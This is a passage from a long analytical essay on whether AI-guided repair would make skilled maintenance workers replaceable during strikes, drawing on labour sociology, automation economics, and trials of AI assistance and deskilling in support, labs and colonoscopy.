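Cotra's first reply was that companies would already have trained AI on this tacit knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' tasks would be profitable. They would have used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The knowledge would then remain even if the workers were gone.

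The retirement of experienced staff already gives some companies a reason to start collecting this knowledge. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* describes software that records the rules senior engineers use to spot trouble. If a rule raises an alarm ten years later, the engineer on duty can see what its author was looking for. Most of this evidence comes from firms that sell such software. In a survey by one of them, more than half of the manufacturers had no solution for the knowledge they lose when skilled people leave. A rule that an engineer has managed to write down is also relational knowledge at most.

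Cotra's second reply was that AI might become good enough at learning in general not to need the records. Given an unfamiliar task, it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

This might well restart an industry that had years to recover. It would help less in a strike, because the AI would have to experiment on real machines. In a chip plant, nobody would know whether a repair had worked until the test wafers came out. If each attempt took a day, ten attempts would take ten days, however fast the AI could think. A facility with a three-week buffer could absorb that delay for one machine, but perhaps not for several at once. Cotra's first reply avoids this delay only if the company has done the recording before the workers walk out.

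Lee's scenario is also far worse than any likely dispute. When one crew stops work, an employer can still turn to technicians at its other plants, engineers from the machine's manufacturer, and retired workers. A crew's knowledge protects it only to the extent that those people lack that knowledge or refuse to help.

### What an AI could not do from a headset

A broader reply to the argument from unwritten skill is that diagnosis is mental work. People find it the hardest part of repair, but an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely would presumably be good at it, because it would already have had to learn plenty that nobody had written down. The only remaining question would be whether a robot could reach the fault and repair it.

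One rough estimate from 2026 shows how much work that leaves. It uses American data on the tasks in each occupation, and covers only the labour needed for an economy devoted to building robots, chips and everything they require:

| Kind of task | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | More than half |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6 per cent |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8 per cent |
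| Work that needs movement and dexterity | 33 per cent |

Maintenance and repair occupations, whose workers often install equipment too, account for 18 per cent of the last group, so hands-on installation, maintenance and repair make up about 6 per cent of all labour in this economy. The estimate relies on broad categories and assumes that AI can match people at all remote work.

Workers who make up a small share of labour can still have considerable leverage, as Crozier's maintenance men did despite being a small minority in their workshops. The 6 per cent figure is more useful for judging how many substitutes an employer would need, which would be fairly few if AI handled the diagnosis.

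Employers can also make those jobs easier. In data centres and aviation, workers often replace a failed module with a spare and send the old one to a workshop. A newcomer can learn to swap a module much faster than to repair one in a cramped cabinet. Xerox's technicians did something similar when they couldn't solve a fault, replacing parts until the problem went away. They called this "shotgunning" and disliked it because they learned nothing about the cause. The manual sometimes recommended replacing every circuit board in the machine, which could be very expensive, but an employer facing a strike might gladly pay for it.

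Swapping modules uses up spares, which shortens the buffer unless someone repairs the old modules or makes new ones. It also fails when the cause lies outside the module. A new pump will not fix a fault in the plant's water supply, just as a new copier would not have helped customers who loaded the paper the wrong way up.

Robots will probably have most difficulty with work that people do by feel where they cannot see, such as reaching a connector behind a flange or a bolt deep inside a cabinet. Stiff cables are also hard to handle because they bend unpredictably. The same estimate includes a guess that today's robots could not do a few per cent of tasks even if a highly capable AI controlled them.

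These jobs are also awkward for AI-directed labour, because the worker can reach the bolt but her head-mounted camera can't show it. The AI would have to rely on her description, and a newcomer might not know whether the resistance she felt came from a tight thread or a crossed one. An experienced technician would know, so somatic knowledge may protect maintainers best in these jobs.

Some critics of AI-directed labour say that instructions can't give a worker muscle memory. She can follow directions about where to put her hands, but speed and a light touch come from repetition. If the AI kept changing the process to improve it, she would have to start practising again each time.

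This is a serious problem for delicate work, but a much smaller one for replacing a failed drive. Electricians and mechanics would already have much of the hand skill they need from their own trades. A good tool can sometimes replace touch, as when a torque wrench clicks at the right tightness. An employer that expected a strike could have its office staff practise the common jobs on spare equipment months in advance, though they could hardly rehearse a fault that nobody had seen before.

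If manual skill is slow to teach, an employer with very capable AI might focus on adapting old factory machinery and drones to do the work. Skilled maintainers would then face little competition from newcomers using AI headsets, but they might be replaced by robots sooner.

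## The case that leverage rests on position and organisation, not skill

The arguments from AI guidance and from unwritten skill both rest on the premise that maintainers' power comes mainly from their knowledge, though they differ on whether AI can supply it. Many labour sociologists would say that this premise overrates knowledge. Workers with modest skills can stop an economy if everything depends on their work, and skilled workers often achieve little if they cannot act together.

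Some economists give another reason why deskilled maintainers could keep their leverage. As machines take over more of a process, each step that still needs a person may become more valuable, even if the step is simple.

### Deskilled workers who stopped the line

Car factories are the standard example. The assembly line let employers replace craftsmen with people who had little or no industrial experience, and many observers in the early twentieth century expected it to end the labour movement. Silver argues that it lowered workers' marketplace power but greatly raised their workplace power, because a few workers could halt a whole plant by stopping one segment of the line. If their plant made a key part, they could halt the rest of the company too.

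*Workers' power under global capitalism* (Selwyn, 2007), a review of Silver's book, describes workshops that make components for immediate assembly because storing them costs money. When one workshop stops, the others soon run out of parts, and the stoppage spreads to outside suppliers. A data centre that kept few spare pumps would be exposed in the same way, even if fitting a pump took little skill.

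Textile workers had no such position. According to Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century, employers often defeated their early attempts to organise, and the workers needed unions strong enough to strike across a whole region or industry. At General Motors in 1936–7, by contrast, a small group of activists set off a wave of strikes even though unemployment was high and the union was weak.

Car companies didn't replace the strikers, even with so many people out of work, partly because strikers often occupied the plant. Nobody could take over their machines until someone removed them by force, so this protection didn't depend on skill. A crew that occupied a data centre could keep out substitutes in the same way, and its employer might hesitate to send police in among expensive computers.

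Silver's evidence probably makes position look like a more reliable source of leverage than it is. Her team counted reports of labour unrest in The Times of London and the New York Times. Those papers were more likely to cover a strike that stopped a car company than one in which the employer hired replacements and carried on.

### Braverman's critics

Several writers in the late 1970s objected that Braverman's account of deskilling made management look too powerful. Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that managers do not always want close control. They often give workers who could do a lot of damage some freedom and status in return for cooperation, a strategy he called "responsible autonomy". An employer might therefore give headsets to the workers who change filters but not to the crew that maintains its only cooling loop.

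Richard Edwards pointed out in *Contested Terrain* (1979) that an employer who builds control into machinery, as on an assembly line, also connects workers who would otherwise have little to do with one another. They work at the same pace, share a grievance and have a common place to stop work. Silver treats his "limits of technical control" as close to her own idea of workplace power. AI guidance might connect workers too, since a software update that set impossible repair times would give every crew using it the same grievance on the same day.

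Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes his time as a machine operator in an American engine factory, where the operators had turned beating their quotas into a game. They played it so keenly that they cooperated with management without much supervision. So workers may have leverage but rarely think of using it. A headset that scored each repair could have a similar effect.

### Why American workers lost leverage

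The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that American workers have a weak bargaining position because governments failed to protect union organising, let the minimum wage lose value and tolerated high unemployment. Since the late 1970s, only the highest-paid tenth have had wage growth close to productivity growth. The institute blames the same policies for this, whereas many economists used to think computers had caused it by raising demand for graduates.

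Its best evidence is about timing. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, its figures imply that graduates earned about 35 per cent more per hour than other workers in 1979 and 63 per cent more in 2000. By 2023 the gap had grown only to about 67 per cent, although employers had adopted far more computing. The late 1990s also make it hard to blame technology, because the internet spread quickly while low unemployment brought most workers healthy pay rises.

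Lorry drivers are a more direct test of whether skill matters. Driving a lorry probably takes about as much skill as it did fifty years ago, and shops depend on deliveries as much as ever. Yet drivers' relative pay fell substantially after the industry was deregulated and its union declined, starting in the 1970s. Organisation therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. But deregulation also made it easier for new firms to compete with unionised ones, so drivers became easier to replace as well as less organised.

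The institute also uses the example of lorry drivers to argue that power determines how employers use technology. Haulage companies first fitted electronic recorders to check that drivers took their required rest. The companies now like the recorders because they can use them to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. A driver could use the same records to prove that he had waited for hours at a port and deserved to be paid for it. The institute imagines that the stronger union of the 1950s would have blocked the device.

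Employers get people to work hard mainly by paying well, so that workers fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. A guidance headset that makes monitoring cheaper therefore gives employers a reason to pay less. The institute thinks a union would usually get employers to choose higher pay instead. It mentions the American screenwriters' contract, which lets writers use AI as a tool but does not let studios use it to undermine writers' claims to credit. A maintenance union might similarly demand that employers never use its members' recorded repairs to guide strike-breakers.

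The institute's data end in 2023 and cover pay across a whole economy, not a crew's ability to block an order. Its explanation also depends partly on how easily workers can be replaced, since high unemployment weakens them by leaving other people waiting for their jobs. Guidance that let a million more people do a chip technician's work would affect technicians much like a sudden rise in unemployment among them.

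### The value of the last human step

Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 per cent. The idea that this remainder could be very valuable comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). Its title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold.

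In Kremer's model, a worker's skill at a step is the average share of the product's value that remains after that step. A skill score of 0.9 could mean that the worker ruins one item in ten, or takes a tenth off the value of every item. Output depends on all the scores multiplied together, so poor work at one step reduces the value of good work at the others.

Suppose a chip plant can make wafers worth up to $100,000 a day, and the share of that value it gets is the product of its scores on four maintenance steps. If people do all four and score 0.9 on each, the plant gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. If machines then take over three of the steps and score 0.99 on each, the share rises to about 87 per cent. The remaining technician is no better at her job than before, but if nobody does her step, the plant now loses about $87,000 a day instead of $66,000.

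How much she can win from this depends on who else could do her step. An untrained replacement who scored 0.5 would cost the plant about $39,000 a day, so the plant would pay a lot to keep her. A guided newcomer who scored 0.89 would cost it only about $1,000 a day. Automating the other steps has made her step more valuable, but she gets little of that value if the newcomer does it nearly as well.

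Kremer also assumes that an employer cannot make up for poor work by hiring more people. That assumption fits delicate repairs, since five novices may be five times as likely as one to cross a thread. It fits filter changes much less well, because an employer can usually make up for slow workers by sending more of them.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. Suppose a technician spends an hour on each of four tasks, and the quality of her work on a task doubles if she spends twice as long on it. If a machine takes over two tasks and matches her old quality, she can spend two hours on each of the others and double their quality, so output rises fourfold. Output would still rise if the machine were only slightly more than half as good as she was.

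Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income. The effect is probably weaker in repair work, where spending longer on a task such as tightening a bolt doesn't improve the result. Technicians would be more likely to use the time saved to look after more machines. The number of jobs would then depend on whether customers bought much more as prices fell, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* for workers in general.

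Imas also shows why the last human step is an attractive target for automation. A firm that spends $10 million automating one of a worker's twenty tasks still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, but spending the same amount on the only task left saves the whole wage. Automating that last task also removes the risk of a strike, so a crew that used its position aggressively would give its employer another reason to buy robots.

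Firms may also automate steps that people do better, because Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that it can be cheaper to let AI carry out several neighbouring steps in a row. In a repair, diagnosis comes between reading the machine's data and writing a plan. An employer might give all three steps to AI even if its best technician was better at diagnosis, and that technician would lose the diagnostic decision that gave Crozier's maintenance men their power.

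### Which tasks AI removes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why automation raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others. Autor and Thompson assume that a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines leave in a job, so the hardest of these determines who qualifies. Automating the easy tasks makes the job more specialised and leaves fewer people qualified for it, while automating the hard tasks lets more people do the job and lowers its pay.

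They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018:

| Occupation | Tasks computers mainly took over | Jobs | Typical hourly pay, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million, falling to 1.11 million | $13.07, rising to $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | Harder ones, such as working out prices | 0.54 million, rising to 1.48 million | $14.30, falling to $12.43 |

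Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They measure expertise indirectly, by how rare and specialised the words in each task description are. They also acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs, that more productive clerks met all the demand for their work.

Taxi driving is closer to AI-directed labour. Drivers once needed to know local streets in detail, until satellite navigation gave that knowledge to anyone with a licence. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this lowered wages but greatly increased the number of drivers. Few passengers would now notice if new drivers replaced all the current ones, and a striking maintenance crew should fear becoming as easy to replace.

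Whether maintainers end up like accounting clerks or taxi drivers depends on what remains after AI takes over the diagnosis. Almost anyone can enter the job if the hardest remaining task is swapping a module, but it may stay closed to most people if that task is fitting a seal by touch. An employer that used AI only for paperwork and routine checks would make its technicians more specialised and so harder to replace.

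### How long a bottleneck lasts

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when that work also grows or becomes extremely valuable. He gives policing and maintaining productive infrastructure as possible examples. Arts and hospitality are probably not bottlenecks, since an economy could keep growing without more of them.

He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that computing power will keep growing. Under these assumptions, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. How wages change before then depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, wages change gradually as AI takes over one task after another. If nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, people who can do them may earn large premiums, but their pay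 drops suddenly when the last of those tasks becomes automatable.

Such a premium exists because only people with a particular skill can do the work, and maintainers would seem likely to earn one while they wait for capable robots. But Restrepo's model also allows for a single skill that everybody has, and good AI guidance would move repair work towards that case. A chip technician would then have no advantage over anyone else who could use a guidance headset.

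High pay for the last human workers could also attract replacements. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that average pay in the remaining human jobs can hold up or even keep rising while total income from work collapses. A few maintainers might then earn a great deal while most other people have little or no income from work.

Guided repairs could shorten the time that repair work remains a bottleneck. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve at a task as data about it accumulate, and headset recordings would be the sort of data needed to train repair robots. When tasks depend heavily on one another, the model's economy still becomes fully automated in the long run, because machines keep improving at the next task in line. The model does not specify how long this takes, so the bottleneck could still last for decades.

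### Substitutes, law and secrecy

A strike costs the employer roughly the daily loss multiplied by the number of days between the buffer running out and replacements being ready. If a stoppage cost $87,000 a day and replacements were ready nine days after the buffer ran out, the employer would lose $783,000. If AI guidance made replacements ready before the buffer ran out, the employer would lose no output, and the crew's unchanged position in the plant would no longer help them.

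Organisation can lengthen the time it takes to replace workers even when skill does not. Technicians at other sites may refuse to cross a picket line, and a contract may bar outsiders from the machines, as regulations did in Crozier's tobacco factories. This is the best reply to the claim that deskilled maintainers would be powerless. Even if potential substitutes could learn the job in an afternoon, that matters less if a union can persuade most of them to stay away.

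But unions usually need the state's protection. Silver notes that their power has historically rested on laws that guarantee the right to unionise and require employers to bargain. The Economic Policy Institute's remedies also depend on a government willing to strengthen workers. An AI-enforced regime that felt threatened by its maintainers could repeal or ignore those laws.

Workers have sometimes organised without such protection. In the 1970s and 1980s, car workers in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea built militant movements despite high unemployment and governments that Selwyn describes as effectively dictatorships. He adds that real industrial wages in São Paulo, the centre of Brazilian car production, rose by an average of 10 per cent a year from 1985 to 1989. However, Brazil's military rulers handed power to a civilian president in 1985, so those pay rises are poor evidence of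 what workers can win under a dictatorship.

The police in those countries could not listen to every conversation in a car plant. If a regime could monitor them all, a strong position might still help workers, because a stoppage at a critical point needs very few people. Four technicians who service the same cooling loop could agree within seconds to stop work, so there would be almost no organising to detect beforehand. But their employer would need only four substitutes.

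## Does AI guidance make skilled maintainers replaceable?

Whether an employer could find four substitutes in time depends partly on how much AI guidance can help someone who has never serviced a cooling loop. Researchers have run several large trials of AI advice, but the largest involve people answering customers' questions by chat, and few involve repair work.

### From sensor reading to training data

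Suppose a cooling pump in a data centre begins to vibrate. Sensors pick up the change, and software compares the readings with those from earlier breakdowns. The guidance system then looks for documents about similar faults. MaintainX, which sells maintenance software, says its assistant draws on manuals, standard procedures and past work orders. From these, an AI model can suggest likely causes, such as a worn bearing or air in the pipes, and a test to tell them apart.

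The instructions reach the worker through a phone, an earpiece or a headset. Vixxo's *AI in the Field* (2026) describes a voice assistant that talks technicians through repairs to equipment such as walk-in coolers, so they can keep both hands on the machine. An augmented-reality headset can lay arrows and text over what the worker sees.

The system also has to notice mistakes. The assistant in *RegulAR* (2026) stores a job as a diagram showing which steps depend on others, and compares it with the view from the worker's camera. If she fitted a new seal before cleaning the housing, such a system could spot the skipped step, work out which later steps were affected and show her how to go back. Twelve people tried the assistant and reported that it helped them understand the task and recover from errors better than an AI model without the diagram. Their reports are encouraging, but they are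 little evidence of how many more repairs people would get right.

After the repair, the sensors show whether the vibration has stopped. The system can store the readings, the suggested causes, the worker's actions and the result. The employer can use this record to train the next version of the system.

That record passes a worker's know-how to her employer. Suppose the system diagnoses a faulty bearing, but an experienced technician notices that the pump vibrates only when the pump next to it is running, and finds a loose pipe bracket. She might once have kept the discovery to herself or shared it with colleagues, as Orr's copier technicians did. If she is wearing a headset, she has also passed it to the guidance system, and a newcomer at another site may soon be able to use it. *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide* (2025) lists gaze, hand movements, speech and progress through the task among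 the data that these devices generate. Gaze data could help capture tacit knowledge because it shows where an expert looks, even when she can't explain what she is looking for.

A technician who expects a dispute can write only "replaced bearing" in a work order, which reveals much less than a full account of the repair. She has less control over what a camera records. An executive at Tignis, which sells software to chip plants, told Semiconductor Engineering that apart from a plant's people, machine learning models are "the only appreciating asset in your fab", because they keep learning while the machines wear out. Some of the value the models gain comes from what those people know.

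Lik-Hang Lee (2026), in *The Shadow Boss*, argues that headset instructions also stop workers from learning in return. A worker who sees only "turn this valve" never finds out why the valve needs turning. Lee reached this conclusion by writing scenarios, not by observing workers. He also reports that when a website called Rentahuman.ai began letting AI agents hire people for physical tasks in February 2026, tens of thousands registered within 48 hours. This bears on whether people would accept such work, but registering takes little effort, and many of them may never have done a job.

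### Novices gain most in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI advice at work. It covered 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who worked for a large American company that sells business software. Their work resembles repair because they spent most of a typical 40-minute chat trying to find out what was wrong with the customer's software.

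From late 2020, the company gave 1,636 of the agents an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the top performers, so it could pick up habits that the best agents had never put into words, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. If repair work behaved the same way, guidance would pass on what the top performers knew and so cut the time needed to train a replacement by well over half.

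But each newcomer in this study joined an existing team, with a manager who gave weekly feedback. A company that replaced all its agents at once would have had no experienced agents to help the new ones. Managers also chose which agents got the assistant first, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger randomised trial that they ran with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The trial is a useful warning about measuring speed. Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents for four weeks in early 2024. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

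Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent. Many agents rarely used it, and using it in every chat would have cut the time by an estimated 27.6 per cent. Customers also gave slightly higher ratings, but they returned with the same problem within three days after nearly 40 per cent of chats, as often as before. A shop may be content with faster diagnosis even if no more problems get fixed, but a plant gains little from a quick repair that fails two days later.

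Agents with low ratings before the trial gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. So an employer that makes its best technicians wear headsets may get slightly worse repairs from them, and might accept that in exchange for recordings of their work.

### Trials closer to repair

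Companies report large gains from guided maintenance. The consultancy BCG says that a transport company whose maintenance staff used headsets had 40 per cent less rework and finished jobs 25 per cent faster. Vixxo claims that its assistant speeds up jobs by 10 to 15 per cent. Both firms are describing their own products or projects, and faster work by existing technicians doesn't show how an employer would manage without them.

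Most repair workers seem to have gained much less so far. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, American installation, maintenance and repair workers reported that generative AI saved about 2.0 per cent of their working hours in late 2024 and about 1.5 per cent in spring 2026. American workers as a whole reported growing savings over much the same period, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The low figure for repairers may just mean that few of them have good tools yet. It also suggests that few employers have tested guidance on the scale needed to replace a crew.

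An experiment on failed robots comes closer to the situation of a guided newcomer. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), experts and novices tried to help a robot that had got stuck, following requests written either by people or by an AI model. Novices did better with the AI's requests in all four kinds of task:

| Task | Novices' success with requests from people | Novices' success with requests from AI |
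|---|---|---|
| Hardware repair | 46 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Controlling the robot remotely | 52 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Integrated maintenance | 59 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Retrieving an object | 36 per cent | 41 per cent |

Hardware repair improved most, which supports the argument that guidance makes maintainers replaceable. But more than a third of the novices' guided repairs still failed, and when retrieving an object with the AI's requests, experts succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for novices. The two sets of requests also came from separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain part of the improvement. The tasks took a minute or two, whereas a chip-plant repair can take days.

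Other tests examine diagnosis alone, without the manual work. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested whether people and AI models could choose the right maintenance action for faults in heating and cooling equipment. Practitioners who said they had experience with the machines scored only 42 per cent on chillers and 44 per cent on air-handling units. AI models correctly answered many of the questions the practitioners got wrong, but the pattern of the models' answers suggested that they were more reliable at recognising the vocabulary of faults than at reasoning about causes.

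This is some evidence against the view that experience makes a maintainer irreplaceable, since most of these people had not learned to read a machine's fault patterns from years around it. But they were answering written questions and could not listen to the chiller or touch the pipe.

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests understanding of data from industrial machines. On the two easier levels, a robotics expert scored above 0.96 out of 1, against 0.68 for the best AI model. The hardest level asked what would have happened if someone had intervened differently, which is close to what a technician must judge before closing a valve. There the expert scored only 0.625, and at least one AI model did better. The expert also needed two working days to build tools and answer 60 questions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the gap between expert and AI is probably out of date.

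### Advice without practised hands

If AI does become able to diagnose faults, workers will still have to do the repairs by hand. Biology laboratories offer a good test of whether AI guidance can replace manual skill, because the work depends on careful handling and a small slip can ruin days of effort.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of hands-on tasks. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Everyone worked without human help, in 39 four-hour sessions.

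Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6 per cent). But for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the AI group. In one task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be zero or large.

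Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That fits the idea that people learn handling partly by watching someone else do it, and that a written answer can't replace watching. A headset that showed a recording of an expert's hands at the right moment might do better than the chatbots in this trial.

An employer facing a strike would also give substitute workers the exact procedure, the right parts and an AI that watched them work. The trial's participants got no procedures or training beyond safety and the use of AI, and the models sometimes gave them wrong technical details. The trial therefore probably understates how much good guidance could help with routine servicing. It is better evidence about unfamiliar work, where nobody has prepared a procedure. In those conditions, nearly everyone failed to finish, despite about 150 hours of practice with capable AI advisers.

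### Known faults and new ones

Most of these trials measure average performance, which depends mainly on common problems. A crew of newcomers that fixed 19 out of 20 faults faster than the old crew would look very good on average, but the twentieth fault could still stop the plant for weeks.

In their customer support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI guidance helped most with moderately rare problems, which a single agent seldom sees but which had come up often enough across the company for the AI to learn from. The assistant made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. In maintenance, a fault that one technician sees every five years may occur almost every month somewhere in a company with fifty sites. After a few cases, a large employer could use AI to guide a newcomer through the repair, and the local expert's memory of the last such fault would lose much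 of its value.

When a fault is new to the whole company, however, there is no record to draw on. The assistant in that study used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and could do little without examples. Current models can reason from manuals and physical principles to a cause that nobody has recorded. The most important gap in these trials is that they don't measure how often current models would be right about a real machine when a novice reports what she sees.

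New faults are also rare by definition, which limits how much they protect skilled workers. Suppose a plant has one a month on average, at random times. A two-week strike would then have about a 60 per cent chance of passing without one. In that case, guided newcomers could keep the plant running, and the strike would show that the plant could manage for two weeks without the strikers' special skill. Over six months, the chance of having no new faults falls below 1 per cent. Skill at handling new faults therefore protects a crew against permanent dismissal more than it helps in a short strike, unless the crew can walk out just after a new fault appears.

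### What happens to skill when AI does the thinking

So far the comparison has been between guided newcomers and a skilled crew whose abilities are intact. But the crew uses the guidance too, and if its own abilities fade, the newcomers will need less skill to match it.

The most discussed evidence comes from doctors who search for growths in the bowel. Their work combines skilled handling with the recognition of faint visual signs, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. In examinations without AI, 19 very experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before the system arrived. The rate fell to 22.4 per cent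 in the three months after. Romańczyk told Fortune reporter Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise, and speculated that the doctors had come to rely on AI too much.

Three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a fifth of their detection rate. The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or a change in the patients could explain the fall. According to The ASCO Post, the detection rate in examinations that used AI was 25.3 per cent, which is also below the rate before AI was introduced. This would be expected if the later patients had fewer growths to find, although the researchers did adjust for age and sex.

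A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. The inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI and 39.5 per cent with it. When they stopped using AI, they did no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

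That second result may matter more for bargaining power than the dispute about skill loss. The inexperienced doctors did better only while they were using the AI. A technician who performs like an expert only while wearing her employer's headset can't take that added ability to a rival firm or withhold it in a strike.

Workers can also learn from guidance, however. In the customer support study, when technical faults took the assistant offline, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI later did better examinations than those trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. Brookings' *Emerging technology can replace workers — or train them for new work* argued some years ago that headsets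 could bring technical training to manual workers on site.

How people use the AI seems to make a great difference. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers worked on two short tasks with a programming library they had never used, half of them with an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, though the point difference in the paper works out to about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging (finding out why code fails). AI users were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

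The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts, and fixed their errors themselves, averaged 65 per cent on the quiz. The four who repeatedly asked it to find or check their mistakes averaged 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, weaker programmers may have relied on the AI more. Still, Shen and Tamkin plausibly suggest that people learned to debug by running into errors and fixing them alone. An employer in a hurry would probably set up a headset to keep maintenance workers from making errors and having to fix them alone.

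### Bainbridge's ironies

This concern is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described operators who monitored automated industrial processes. Designers automated whatever they could, partly because they thought people unreliable, and left the operators the tasks they did not know how to automate, which were often the hardest. The operators also had to take over when the automation failed, although they no longer controlled the process often enough to stay good at it.

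Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator might become inexperienced after years of watching a machine do the job. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on what they had learned by running it manually, but their successors would never have had that practice. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on training, because people so seldom had to step in. Simulators could help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

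Her argument also applies easily to guided repair. Guidance would handle familiar faults and leave the crew the ones it could not solve. Technicians learn to solve those partly by diagnosing hundreds of ordinary faults, which the headset would now do for them. A security consultant quoted by Semiconductor Engineering raised the same problem for software firms, asking who would become the next senior developers if AI replaced all the junior ones.

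At first, this could strengthen the bargaining power of workers who learned their trade before AI guidance arrived. Only they would be able to handle the worst faults, and they would become scarcer as they retired. An employer that noticed in time might pay them well to stay and train others. The advantage would last for the rest of their careers at most.

Bainbridge also noticed that deskilled operators sometimes insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status their work no longer justified. They could evidently press this demand, at least for a time, but any success would not have been due to their skill.

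### Fragility without leverage

Workers' leverage comes from the difference between what happens when they work and what happens when they refuse. A facility's urgent need for skilled people therefore gives its workers leverage only if they have the skill. Skill loss can remove that difference and also make the facility more likely to fail.

Suppose a new kind of fault stops a chip plant. The table shows how long the repair might take in three cases, with invented figures:

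| Situation | Repair time if the crew works | Repair time if it strikes and guided newcomers take over | Delay the strike adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew has kept its skill | 2 days | 30 days | 28 days |
| The crew has lost its skill through disuse | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| AI can diagnose new faults and guide anyone through the repair | 2 days | 2 days | None |

The skilled crew can make a strong threat. Once the crew loses its skill, the fault puts the plant in much greater danger, but the crew can't offer to end the shutdown any sooner than newcomers could. Its bargaining position would be weak even though management would be desperate for help. In the last case, the plant is robust and the crew's position is just as weak.

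A ruler who kept power through AI might therefore end up with computers that nobody could restore after an unusual failure, yet no group of workers would have gained a say in what the ruler did. The danger would restrain the ruler only by giving a reason to keep some people well trained, and those people would then have leverage again. The ruler might not see the danger in time, because years of smooth running would make the training look like a waste of money.

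If newcomers can't work without AI guidance, anyone who can interrupt it can stop repairs, including the people who run the network or the company that supplies the model. A data centre that hosted its own guidance system would be especially vulnerable, because a fault that shut down the centre could also shut down the guidance needed to repair it. An employer can guard against this by keeping a copy of the system elsewhere.

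### A decisive test

None of these trials measures how long it would take to replace a whole crew if the new workers had to handle unfamiliar faults without the old crew's help, which is what a striking crew or its employer would most want to know.

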